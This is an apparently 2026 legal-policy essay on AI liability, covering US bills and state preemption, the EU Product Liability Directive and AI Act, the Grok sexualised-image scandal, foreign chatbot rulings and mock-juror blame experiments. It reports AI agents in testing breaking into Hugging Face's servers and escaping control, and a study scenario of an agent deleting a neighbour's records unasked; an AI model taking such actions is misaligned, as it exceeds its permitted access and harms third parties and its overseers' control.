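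Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI on 14 October cite its admissions about Hugging Face, and that Iowa has a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. The states use the agents' actions as part of their evidence that OpenAI's promises of safety were unfounded. Iowa will have to connect a test inside the company to its own residents, none of whom is known to have lost anything. Its argument would be easier if Iowans had bought a product because of promises that the test disproved. No court appears to have ruled on the claim yet.

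### Bills before and after the break-ins

Members of Congress had already written several AI proposals when the break-ins came to light.

| Proposal | Date | What it would do | Connection to an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | September 2025 | Treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court | Followed testimony by parents of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | June 2026 | Require safety plans and suspend some state laws for three years | Written before the break-ins became public |
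| AI Kill Switch Act | July 2026 | Let the government order a model shut down | Names the Hugging Face break-in |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Require audits and fast incident reports, and allow emergency orders | Official summary names none |
| Senate draft | September 2026 | Create a duty of care and let the government block releases | No published text |

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act two weeks after the parents testified. It would settle whether a chatbot is a product or a service. It would matter more to Ruth than any of the later bills, because those deal with catastrophes. The bill doesn't appear to have reached a vote.

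Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the Hugging Face break-in when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that their draft is dated 13 July, three days before anyone disclosed the break-in. This fits Kingdon's account of how policymakers attach existing proposals to new problems. The bill would make developers report a short list of events, such as ten deaths or a loss of control, but only when they happen outside "structured testing". OpenAI's models were in a test when they got out, so the company could argue that the bill would not have required it to report the break-in.

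The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the same day, deals better with this kind of event. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office says developers would have to report a loss of control even if it hurt nobody, whereas the state laws count one only if it kills or injures someone. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four reporting triggers require no harm and that the deadline fell from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that reported ten days late could owe $10 million. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

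The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed outside body to assess their safety measures continuously. The body would have 72 hours to report any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The power over internal use matters because one of OpenAI's models was never meant for the public. The first order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the company could challenge either. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

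Even so, the Secretary probably could not have suspended that model over the Hugging Face break-in. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, and allows emergency orders only for present or impending risks of that size. It would also bar federal officials from restricting a frontier model on those grounds in any other way. Revisions in November reportedly address near misses and corrective orders. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the original bill went to committee the day it was introduced.

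Cruz and Klobuchar, who wrote the TAKE IT DOWN Act, have been negotiating a Senate bill with John Thune, the majority leader. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Nobody has published the bill's text, so it isn't known whether an injured person could sue a developer for breaching the design requirement. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

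In October, a House Democrat proposed a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by new AI systems to sue the developers. On the same day, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Neither appears to have come close to becoming law.

### The dispute over state laws

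The debate over whether federal law should override state AI laws began before the break-ins. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome, and states with such laws risked losing some federal broadband money. The order singled out Colorado's law. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so overriding these laws would still require courts to agree with the task force or Congress to pass a statute. The order called for a draft statute that would spare state laws on child safety.

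The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have suspended state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. It would not have affected state laws on the use of AI. Trahan's office expected it to displace a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks. The office described the laws on catastrophic AI risks in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the national version. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour.

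The line between development and use is harder to draw than the draft implied. New York now forbids chatbots designed to flatter children. A developer could argue that flattery comes from how it trained the model, so the law regulates development. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by listing what states may not regulate (transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports) and by expressly preserving laws that protect minors. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside audits, had objected to parts of the June draft. In endorsements collected by Capitol Releases, Purser praised the later bill's "narrower preemption", though AVERI also has an interest in a bill that requires audits.

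The FRONTIER Act would also preserve laws that apply to everyone, which should include tort and consumer-protection law. Riegel lost his claim over a burst catheter because the federal medical-device statute barred states from imposing any "requirement" different from federal ones. Courts would have less reason to read the FRONTIER Act as barring such claims, so Ruth could still sue. A company might argue, however, that a verdict faulting it for skipping an outside audit amounts to a state rule on audits.

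Obernolte argues that developers need clear national rules. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors warn of a patchwork of state regulations in their summary. A company can't easily train one model for Illinois and another for Idaho. The break-ins add a reason for national rules that the sponsors did not have in June. An agent tested in one state can damage a company in another within hours, and California's own law gave its emergency office little information about the biggest case so far. A federal agency could collect reports from every developer and, under this bill, could stop a developer.

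Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the June draft's override a "generational mistake". He argued that it would turn states' minimum standards into a national maximum, and that states have protected people while Congress stalled. State legislatures have in fact passed many more AI protections than Congress has. A weak federal law would also be difficult to replace. For example, Congress took 44 years after its first law on cigarette warnings to give the FDA authority over tobacco.

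The argument that state laws form a patchwork is weakest for the laws that the FRONTIER Act would displace. Those laws share one definition of an incident, so a developer faces much the same reporting duty three times. State rules on chatbots and children differ far more, and the bill would leave those subjects to the states. The better argument for an override is that the federal version is stronger, but it would not be if the Senate kept the override and removed the 72-hour deadline or the emergency orders.

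### The next Congress

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that they plan to require independent tests of advanced AI, strengthen consumer protection and perhaps clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm. The article names no bills. Any bill that has not passed by early January lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

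Trump can still veto any bill the new majorities pass, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A law on AI liability therefore needs his support or many Republican votes. The TAKE IT DOWN Act had both, but it placed no requirements on the companies that build AI.

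## How the European Union and other countries have responded

The European Union (EU) began drafting AI laws before chatbots had harmed many people. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and two liability laws in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One liability law is due to apply within days. The Commission withdrew the other, and legislators have postponed a large part of the AI Act.

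### Software as a product

An EU directive tells member states what their national laws must achieve. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces one from 1985. Like strict liability in the United States, it doesn't require proof of carelessness. The new version lists software as a product, so a company would have difficulty arguing in a European court that its app is only a service.

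The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A health app that launched in 2025 stays under the old rules, and courts will have to decide whether changing the model behind its chatbot makes it a new product.

Suppose that Ruth lives in Budapest and the app launches in Hungary in January 2027. The companies' best argument would be that the software worked and only the information was wrong. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian newspaper reader who had a toxic reaction after following a health column's advice to treat pain with grated horseradish. The column gave the time to leave it on the skin as two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that wrong advice doesn't make a printed newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble also excludes pure information, such as the content of e-books. No court has yet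 decided whether a chatbot's "once a day" is information of this kind or a malfunction of the software that composed it.

### Evidence and presumptions

Many European countries have had little or nothing like American discovery. Under the directive, Ruth would first have to show that her claim is plausible, which she could do with the saved chat, her prescription and the hospital's diagnosis. The court must then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests on dosage questions. The order can cover only what is necessary and proportionate, and the judge must consider trade secrets. American discovery usually reaches further, but under the directive, if a company withholds the evidence, the court must presume that its product was defective. Tesla's failure to find its crash data in the Benavides case might have led to that presumption in Europe.

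A court must also presume a defect in two other situations:

- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage while someone was using the product in a foreseeable way.

Ruth would rely on the malfunction rule, which allows much the same inference that Ramakrishnan wants American jurors to be able to draw. Once Ruth has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect, and kidney damage is typical of an overdose. If the technology is so complex that she faces "excessive difficulties" in proving her case, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link if she shows that it is likely.

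The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by proving that Ruth was already taking a tablet daily before she opened the app. A Hungarian court could even presume the causal link, which Ruth would have to prove herself in California.

Some American defences would be weaker in Budapest. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the cause was its own software update or its failure to supply a safety update. Terms of service cannot limit its liability to Ruth. A pharmacist's mistake would not reduce what it owes Ruth, although Ruth's own carelessness could. If the developer's model was defective, the app company and the developer would each be liable for the full amount. If the developer were American, Ruth could also pursue the firm that imported the model or the developer's authorised representative in the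 EU. This partly answers Tran's worry about foreign developers, but only for people in Europe.

The company could still argue that the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. The directive also gives Ruth no right to punitive damages, and it leaves compensation for pain and suffering to Hungarian law. If the chatbot had caused Ruth to lose her savings instead of harming her health, she would have no claim under the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that companies selling AI agents under their own brand will likewise be strictly liable for injuries but not for lost money.

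The directive could change what the company does before anyone is hurt. If harm is easier to prove, enough victims might sue and win that the dose check would save the company more than it costs, but nobody will know for years.

### Which countries are ready

By September 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law, according to Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at Reed Smith. Twelve other countries had drafts and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

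Germany's parliament passed its new product liability law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) reports that a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, about three weeks after the EU deadline. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) notes that the Austrian government had not sent parliament a bill by 4 December.

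These delays matter because a person normally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until her country has passed a law to implement it. If Ruth lived in Vienna, she might have to sue under Austria's existing product liability law, or seek compensation from the Austrian state for implementing the directive late.

Member states may not make the rules stricter or looser except where the directive allows it, but differences have appeared. Finland won't let companies argue that a defect was undiscoverable, an exclusion the directive permits. The Finnish and Swedish drafts also drop the word "excessive" from "excessive difficulties", which would make it easier for claimants to win a presumption. Lanphear and colleagues doubt that the directive allows this and expect claimants to choose the country whose rules favour them most. They write for lawyers who defend manufacturers and so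 have reason to notice every difference that helps a claimant.

### The liability law that the Commission withdrew

The AI Liability Directive would have covered lawsuits based on carelessness, including claims with no injury or property damage. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a duty of care and that the breach had probably influenced the AI system's output, the court would have presumed a causal link between the breach and the output. Judges could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

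In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

The argument resumed in the European Parliament in October 2026, after the break-ins by AI agents. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that AI companies should be liable in the same way as the charger's maker. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

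The Product Liability Directive treats a chatbot that injures someone much like a faulty charger. The AI Act works through duties and fines, so it doesn't compensate anyone. Some cases fall outside both laws. A job applicant like Derek Mobley has suffered no injury or property damage, so the Product Liability Directive would not help him. It would not have helped Hugging Face either, because only individuals can claim under it. It also exempts a manufacturer that never put its product on the market or into service, and one of the OpenAI models in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal prototype.

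Van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing and development, which would close the last of these gaps. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, discusses how hard it is to divide responsibility among the companies behind one system. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. As with the Illinois shield, the framework's value to victims would depend on whether it added liability or capped it.

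### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 of the AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. High-risk systems include some medical devices and software that screens job applicants. An incident is serious if it leads, even indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A company must report once it finds a reasonable likelihood that its system was the cause. It has at most 15 days, or 10 after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

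California's SB 53 sets much the same limit but covers much larger-scale dangers. One overdose would be enough to trigger Article 73 if Ruth's app counted as high-risk. That would probably depend on whether the app was legally a medical device, which American regulators have also found hard to decide for chatbots.

The reporting article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, when the Commission and national authorities started enforcing most of the Act (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). But amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed the rules for high-risk systems, the only systems the article covers, so it will have little practical effect until those rules apply. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, its members proposed in March that the rules apply from 2 December 2027 for uses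 such as hiring, policing and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, which would include medical devices. On that timetable, Ruth's overdose could go unreported until more than five years after the Commission first proposed rules on who pays for such injuries.

The postponement also weakens the Product Liability Directive. Under the directive, courts presume a product is defective if the claimant shows that it broke a mandatory safety rule, and the high-risk rules would have added many such rules.

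Developers of the most capable general models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The amendments left this duty in place. Stanciuc reports that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins by their agents.

### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network X. In late December 2025, X users began asking it to undress people in photographs, and it often did so in public replies. It produced more than 3 million sexualised images in under two weeks, including over 23,000 of children, according to Gadget Review's *EU Probe Targets Grok Over 3 Million Sexual Deepfakes*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated those figures from a sample.

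Since one company caused the same harm in many countries at once, the case allows a fairer comparison of legal systems than most.

| Place | First formal step | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| India | 2 January: ministry gives X 72 hours to report on its fixes | X removed some posts and accounts |
| Indonesia | 10 January: government blocks Grok | Access returned on 1 February, with conditions |
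| Malaysia | 11 January: regulator blocks Grok | Access returned on 23 January, after X added safeguards |
| United Kingdom | 12 January: Ofcom, the communications regulator, opens an investigation | No decision |
| California | 14 January: attorney general opens an investigation, and two days later orders xAI to stop | No penalty announced, as far as is known |
| EU | 26 January: Commission opens an investigation | No decision |

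xAI limited Grok's image editing to paying users on 9 January and, five days later, said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Both changes came before the Commission opened its case. Several governments were threatening X at the same time, and advertisers and the public were angry too, so nobody can say which pressure worked.

The two blocks were the fastest penalty, but they cut off everyone who used Grok for other purposes. Both governments lifted them in return for promises that did not solve the problem. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit material was still on the platform. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Grok still made sexualised images on request,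 even when users said the people shown had not consented.

By then Ofcom had begun deciding whether X had broken the law. It could fine the company 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). The investigation has led X to make one change, which is to block pornographic content for users who have not verified their age.

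The Commission relies on the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. None of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok (Vergnolle, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026), and one rated the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". X broke that assurance within months, which ought to make this a strong case, but a decision may take a long time, judging by the Commission's earlier cases. The Commission took almost two years to fine X €120 million over other matters, including its misleading blue checkmarks (Bellissens, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). At that pace, a Grok decision would come in January 2028. A case against Meta over scam advertisements has taken 31 months just to reach preliminary findings (European Commission,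 *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

French criminal investigators acted sooner. They widened an existing inquiry into X and searched its Paris offices in February. According to Le Monde, they came to suspect that Musk had encouraged the controversy to raise the company's value.

In the United States, private plaintiffs sued within weeks. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI on 15 January over fake images of herself, and other plaintiffs later filed class actions. Vergnolle cites one complaint alleging that xAI left out guardrails standard in the industry. No court appears to have awarded damages. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal rule began to apply only in May, too late to help the people in the first wave.

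### A new ban attached to a deregulation bill

The EU also passed a law in response. In November 2025, before the scandal, the Commission had proposed amendments to make the AI Act easier for businesses to follow. Legislators added a ban on "nudification" tools and agreed on the package on 7 May 2026 (European Commission, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, 2026). The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*), about eleven months after the images appeared. Congress took about as long to change US drug law after Lenz's warning about thalidomide.

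The episode fits Birkland's theory better than any other in the recent history of AI law, because the harm was sudden, unusual and public from the first day. Kingdon's theory explains the speed of the response, since a bill was already moving through Parliament. But the bill that introduced the ban also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so people exposed to a well-publicised harm gained protection while those facing less visible harms, such as biased hiring software, had to wait.

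The ban covers systems designed to make such images and systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent them (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). The second part matters for Grok, because the maker of a general chatbot can say it was not designed to make such images. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced its existing ones. Her argument is persuasive for X, but weaker for the many undressing apps that are far too small to count as very large platforms under the Digital Services Act.

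### Court rulings on AI errors

Courts outside the United States have mostly dealt with smaller losses. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the case behind California's AB 316, the British Columbia tribunal ruled in February 2024, about fifteen months after Jake Moffatt bought his tickets, that the airline had been careless about the accuracy of its chatbot. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada argued that he could have found the right policy elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt lost only money. Canadian negligence law also seldom covers purely financial losses, but it makes an exception when a business carelessly misleads a customer who relies on it. Small-claims decisions like this one don't bind other courts.

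A Chinese court reached the opposite result on different facts. A user asked an AI app about a university campus and got wrong information. When he challenged it, the chatbot promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which handles online disputes. He sued there for 9,999 yuan. In a decision reported in January 2026, the court held that an AI system cannot make a binding promise on its company's behalf unless the company has authorised it. The court treated the chatbot as a service, so the user had to prove that the company was careless. It found that the company had given clear warnings and used accepted methods to improve accuracy, and that the user had shown no real loss.

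The Hangzhou court accepted the argument that Ruth's companies would raise in California but could no longer easily raise in Hungary. Chinese companies can still lose under this rule. In 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a company to pay 10,000 yuan because its image generator reproduced the superhero Ultraman and because the company had no complaints system, risk warnings or labels on its pictures.

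Defamation claims abroad have had mixed results. Tran describes an Australian mayor who threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. He never went to court, and Tran uses the case to show how hard it is to decide which country's courts and laws apply. In September 2025, the German campaign group Campact won a Hamburg court order requiring xAI to stop Grok from repeating a false claim that taxpayers fund the group. Grok had posted the claim publicly on X, whereas Mark Walters lost his case against OpenAI over a statement that one sceptical journalist had read in private.

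### Whether early rules made the response faster

Platform laws that the EU and the UK Parliament passed in 2022 and 2023 allowed the European Commission and Ofcom to open cases against X in January 2026 without waiting for a victim to sue. But California's attorney general opened an investigation the same month under older, general powers, and no regulator in Europe had reached a decision on Grok eleven months later.

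The AI laws that the EU wrote in advance have also changed before anyone could use them. Companies said they could not comply with the high-risk rules on time because the technical standards were unfinished, which is a real difficulty for anyone writing detailed rules about a new technology. Colorado's legislators likewise replaced their law on automated decisions before it took effect. The Product Liability Directive survived almost intact. It updates a forty-year-old law that covers all products, including software. Dickinson recommends this kind of modest, general change, although he would probably think the directive too generous to claimants.

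Compensation matters more to an injured person than speed, and Europe has no track record on compensation yet. A lawsuit over an app launched in January 2027 is unlikely to reach an appeals court before 2029. The directive requires countries to publish final judgments from their appeals courts and the Commission to collect them in a public database. This should make European cases easier to count than American ones, although the database will omit cases that settle.

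## Experiments on how jurors assign blame for AI

An American jury can assign fault only to people and organisations. The jurors in Benavides divided it between the driver and Tesla, and could not give Autopilot a share. The verdict doesn't show whether any of them blamed the software itself or, if so, which party they assigned that blame to. Researchers study how jurors reassign blame for software by asking mock jurors to read and decide an invented case. Their answers matter even though most lawsuits settle, because lawyers negotiate settlements by estimating what a jury would do.

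### What one percentage point is worth

In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested mock jurors on four invented cases. Each victim lost $100,000, which makes it easy to follow how percentages of fault become damages under different states' rules.

Under comparative negligence, the court reduces the award by the victim's share of the fault. Under contributory negligence, which Maryland and a few other states keep, a victim with any share of the fault gets nothing. Many states compromise by barring only victims whose share reaches 50% or 51%.

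When a case has several defendants, each pays only its own share of the award under proportionate liability. Joint and several liability can make any defendant at fault owe the whole award, though some states apply it only to a defendant with most of the fault.

In the first three rows of this table, every defendant can pay. In the last three, the victim is blameless, the AI company can pay and the other defendant has no money.

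| Rule | Finding | Victim collects | One point higher | Victim collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence | Victim 0% | $100,000 | Victim 1% | $99,000 |
| Contributory negligence | Victim 0% | $100,000 | Victim 1% | Nothing |
| Comparative negligence with a 50% bar | Victim 49% | $51,000 | Victim 50% | Nothing |
| Proportionate liability | Company 0% | Nothing | Company 1% | $1,000 |
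| Joint and several liability | Company 0% | Nothing | Company 1% | $100,000 |
| Joint and several liability from 51% | Company 50% | $50,000 | Company 51% | $100,000 |

Each state combines a rule about the victim's own fault with a rule about how defendants share liability. Suppose a jury awards $100,000 and puts 1% of the fault on the victim, 1% on a rich company and 98% on someone with no money. The victim collects $99,000 from the company under comparative negligence with joint liability, $1,000 under comparative negligence with proportionate liability, and nothing under contributory negligence. If a jury put 1% of the fault on Ruth for not checking her pill box, her negligence claim would lose 1% of its value in California and all of it in Maryland.

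### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They taught them a simplified legal test of fault: the conduct was careless, the harm would not have happened without it, and the harm was foreseeable. Each participant then judged two of the four cases:

- A fan cloned an influencer's voice, and a scammer used one of the recordings to convince her husband that she had been kidnapped.
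- A man with kidney disease followed a chatbot's diet plan and a friend's advice to fast, ignoring the chatbot's warning to see a doctor.
- An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot. The company trained its model on the file, other users extracted passages, and the author lost a book deal.
- A restaurant owner asked an AI agent to fix a slow website, and it deleted a neighbour's business records from their shared server.

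In the first phase, participants divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the AI system, the company that built and ran it, and the person who used it. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Before the third phase, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and a calculator showed the sums as they typed.

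In the first phase, 36% of participants (95% confidence interval: 30% to 43%) gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. They blamed the AI in nearly four in ten answers about the novel and the deleted records, but in only 16% of answers about the kidnapping and 10% about the diet. One participant assigned the agent 65% of the fault for deleting the records without asking, and thought the company deserved no separate blame. Another assigned the agent 35%, but reasoned that the agent could delete files only if the company allowed it to. Participants who thought their own AI tools had more of a mind were hardly more likely to blame the AI.

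In the case of the novel, three participants first assigned 10% of the blame to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. They then did different things with the AI's 15%. The last two columns show what the author would collect if the editor had no money.

| Second answer | Author | Company | Editor | Proportionate liability | Joint liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
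| Gave it all to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Shared it out in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| Raised the author's and editor's shares, cut the company's | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Nguyen and colleagues call this movement "blame leakage", and how much they found depends on which division of blame is treated as neutral. If the company should take on the AI's whole share, as an employer answers for an employee, blame leaked to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 answers (73%), including the second participant's in the table. If the AI's blame should be shared in proportion, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers (27%), including only the last of the three participants' answers. The lower figure is better evidence of a tilt against victims and users, because American courts commonly use the same proportional method when one defendant cannot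 pay.

Even the lower figure may be too high. No group of participants answered a second time with the AI still on the list, so some of the movement could be people changing their minds for other reasons. About a quarter of the 97 answers also came from the kidnapping and diet cases, which the researchers wrote so that the company had not contributed to the harm. Participants who moved the AI's share to the user in those cases may have been right to do so.

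Lawsuits are also less of a threat when jurors shift blame to victims. If jurors put a quarter of the fault on each patient, the dose check in Ruth's app would pay for itself only if at least 80% of victims sued and won, up from 60%.

### Whether jurors adjust the facts to fit the money

Under a rule with a sharp threshold, a juror who wants a victim to be paid could lower the victim's share of the blame from 50% to 49%. To see how often this happens, Nguyen and colleagues taught such a rule to a random two-thirds of the participants, and taught the rest only comparative negligence and proportionate liability.

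Participants who had learned a threshold rule crossed the threshold in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 in the other group. Across all four threshold rules, learning one made a finding on the victim's side 3.9 percentage points more likely (interval 0.3 to 7.6). No single rule had a clear effect, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate one. For joint liability from 51%, for example, the interval ran from a 1.3-point fall to a 14.9-point rise. The test of contributory negligence was weak because fewer than a quarter of the relevant answers started with the victim's share between 1% and 20%, the range the researchers had wanted.

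None of the participants who crossed a threshold and gave a reason mentioned the money. One cut the victim's share from 50% to 49% and called it "a small adjustment". Another raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming that the company had led the editor to think the manuscript was safe, although the facts did not include this.

Real verdicts suggest that the temptation also exists outside the laboratory. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Eli Best and John Donohue, who found that juries in states with a 51% bar were less likely to put more than half the fault on a victim than those in states without a bar. This difference is in the same direction as the small effect in the experiment, but the states may differ in other ways, so the comparison can't prove that the rule caused it.

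### Crashes of automated cars

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked participants to assign blame for crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. When only one made a mistake, people blamed that one. When both did, people blamed the machine less than the human. In the first study, with 786 participants, the human's blame rating was about 17 points higher than the machine's, which averaged around 60. In the second, the machine's rating was 76 when it drove alone and 60 when a human was meant to supervise it. The difference disappeared in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

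The Benavides jurors fit the main pattern by putting two-thirds of the fault on the driver. Awad and colleagues feared that juries would blame manufacturers too little when a car shares control with its driver, and suggested that federal safety rules might be needed instead.

*Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) found that trial judges tended to treat driverless cars more harshly than human-driven ones. Its two experiments involved 967 judges, most of them American. In one, 531 judges read about a taxi that hit a jaywalker who was glancing at her phone. Glare from a mirrored building had fooled either the human driver or the sensors of a driverless car. On average, the judges assigned 52% of the fault to the driverless taxi and 43% to the human-driven one. The pedestrian could recover damages only if the taxi bore at least half the fault, so 67% of the judges would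 have awarded her something in the driverless version and 51% in the human-driven version.

In the second experiment, the taxi company had accepted full liability, and the judges only had to value the pedestrian's pain and suffering. For the same injury, the average award was $330,000 when the taxi was driverless and $256,000 when a human was driving. The median was $100,000 in both versions, so the difference in averages came from the smallest and largest awards.

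The results probably differ because the studies varied who else could be blamed. Awad and colleagues compared a machine with the person sharing its controls, while Rachlinski and Wistrich compared a taxi with a pedestrian. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that people expect more of machines than of humans, so they blame a person who overrides or fails to supervise a machine, but also a machine that fails by itself. In *Who Is to Blame for Crashes Involving Autonomous Vehicles?*, Pollanen and colleagues (2020) asked 396 people about crashes of fully autonomous cars. Participants put little blame on the user and a lot on the manufacturer and the government.

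A chatbot conversation resembles shared control, because the user asks the question and decides what to do with the answer. An agent that breaks into another company's servers unsupervised is more like the driverless taxi. If these findings carry over, juries would probably be more sympathetic to developers in cases like Ruth's than in cases like Hugging Face's.

### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

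In the experiments on doctors, the defendant is a professional who had advice from an AI system. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited about 2,000 American adults and analysed 1,356 answers. In the scenarios, an AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher score meant a lower risk of liability.

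Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with new samples, including 1,202 American adults surveyed in 2023 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026).

| AI's advice | Doctor's decision | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Unusual dose | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 |
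| Unusual dose | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 |

The 2020 participants slightly preferred the doctor who accepted the AI's unusual dose to the one who refused it and gave the standard one. Legal scholars had expected doctors to be safest if they gave standard care whatever the AI advised. In the later sample, the difference between those two doctors was too small to distinguish from chance. Rejecting standard advice remained the riskiest choice, but the gap between the best and worst scores fell from 1.9 points to 0.7. The researchers used different survey panels, so the change may not reflect a shift in public opinion.

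Tacconelli and colleagues also asked 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Like the American public, these doctors thought accepting standard advice was more reasonable than rejecting it, and saw no clear difference between accepting and rejecting the unusual dose.

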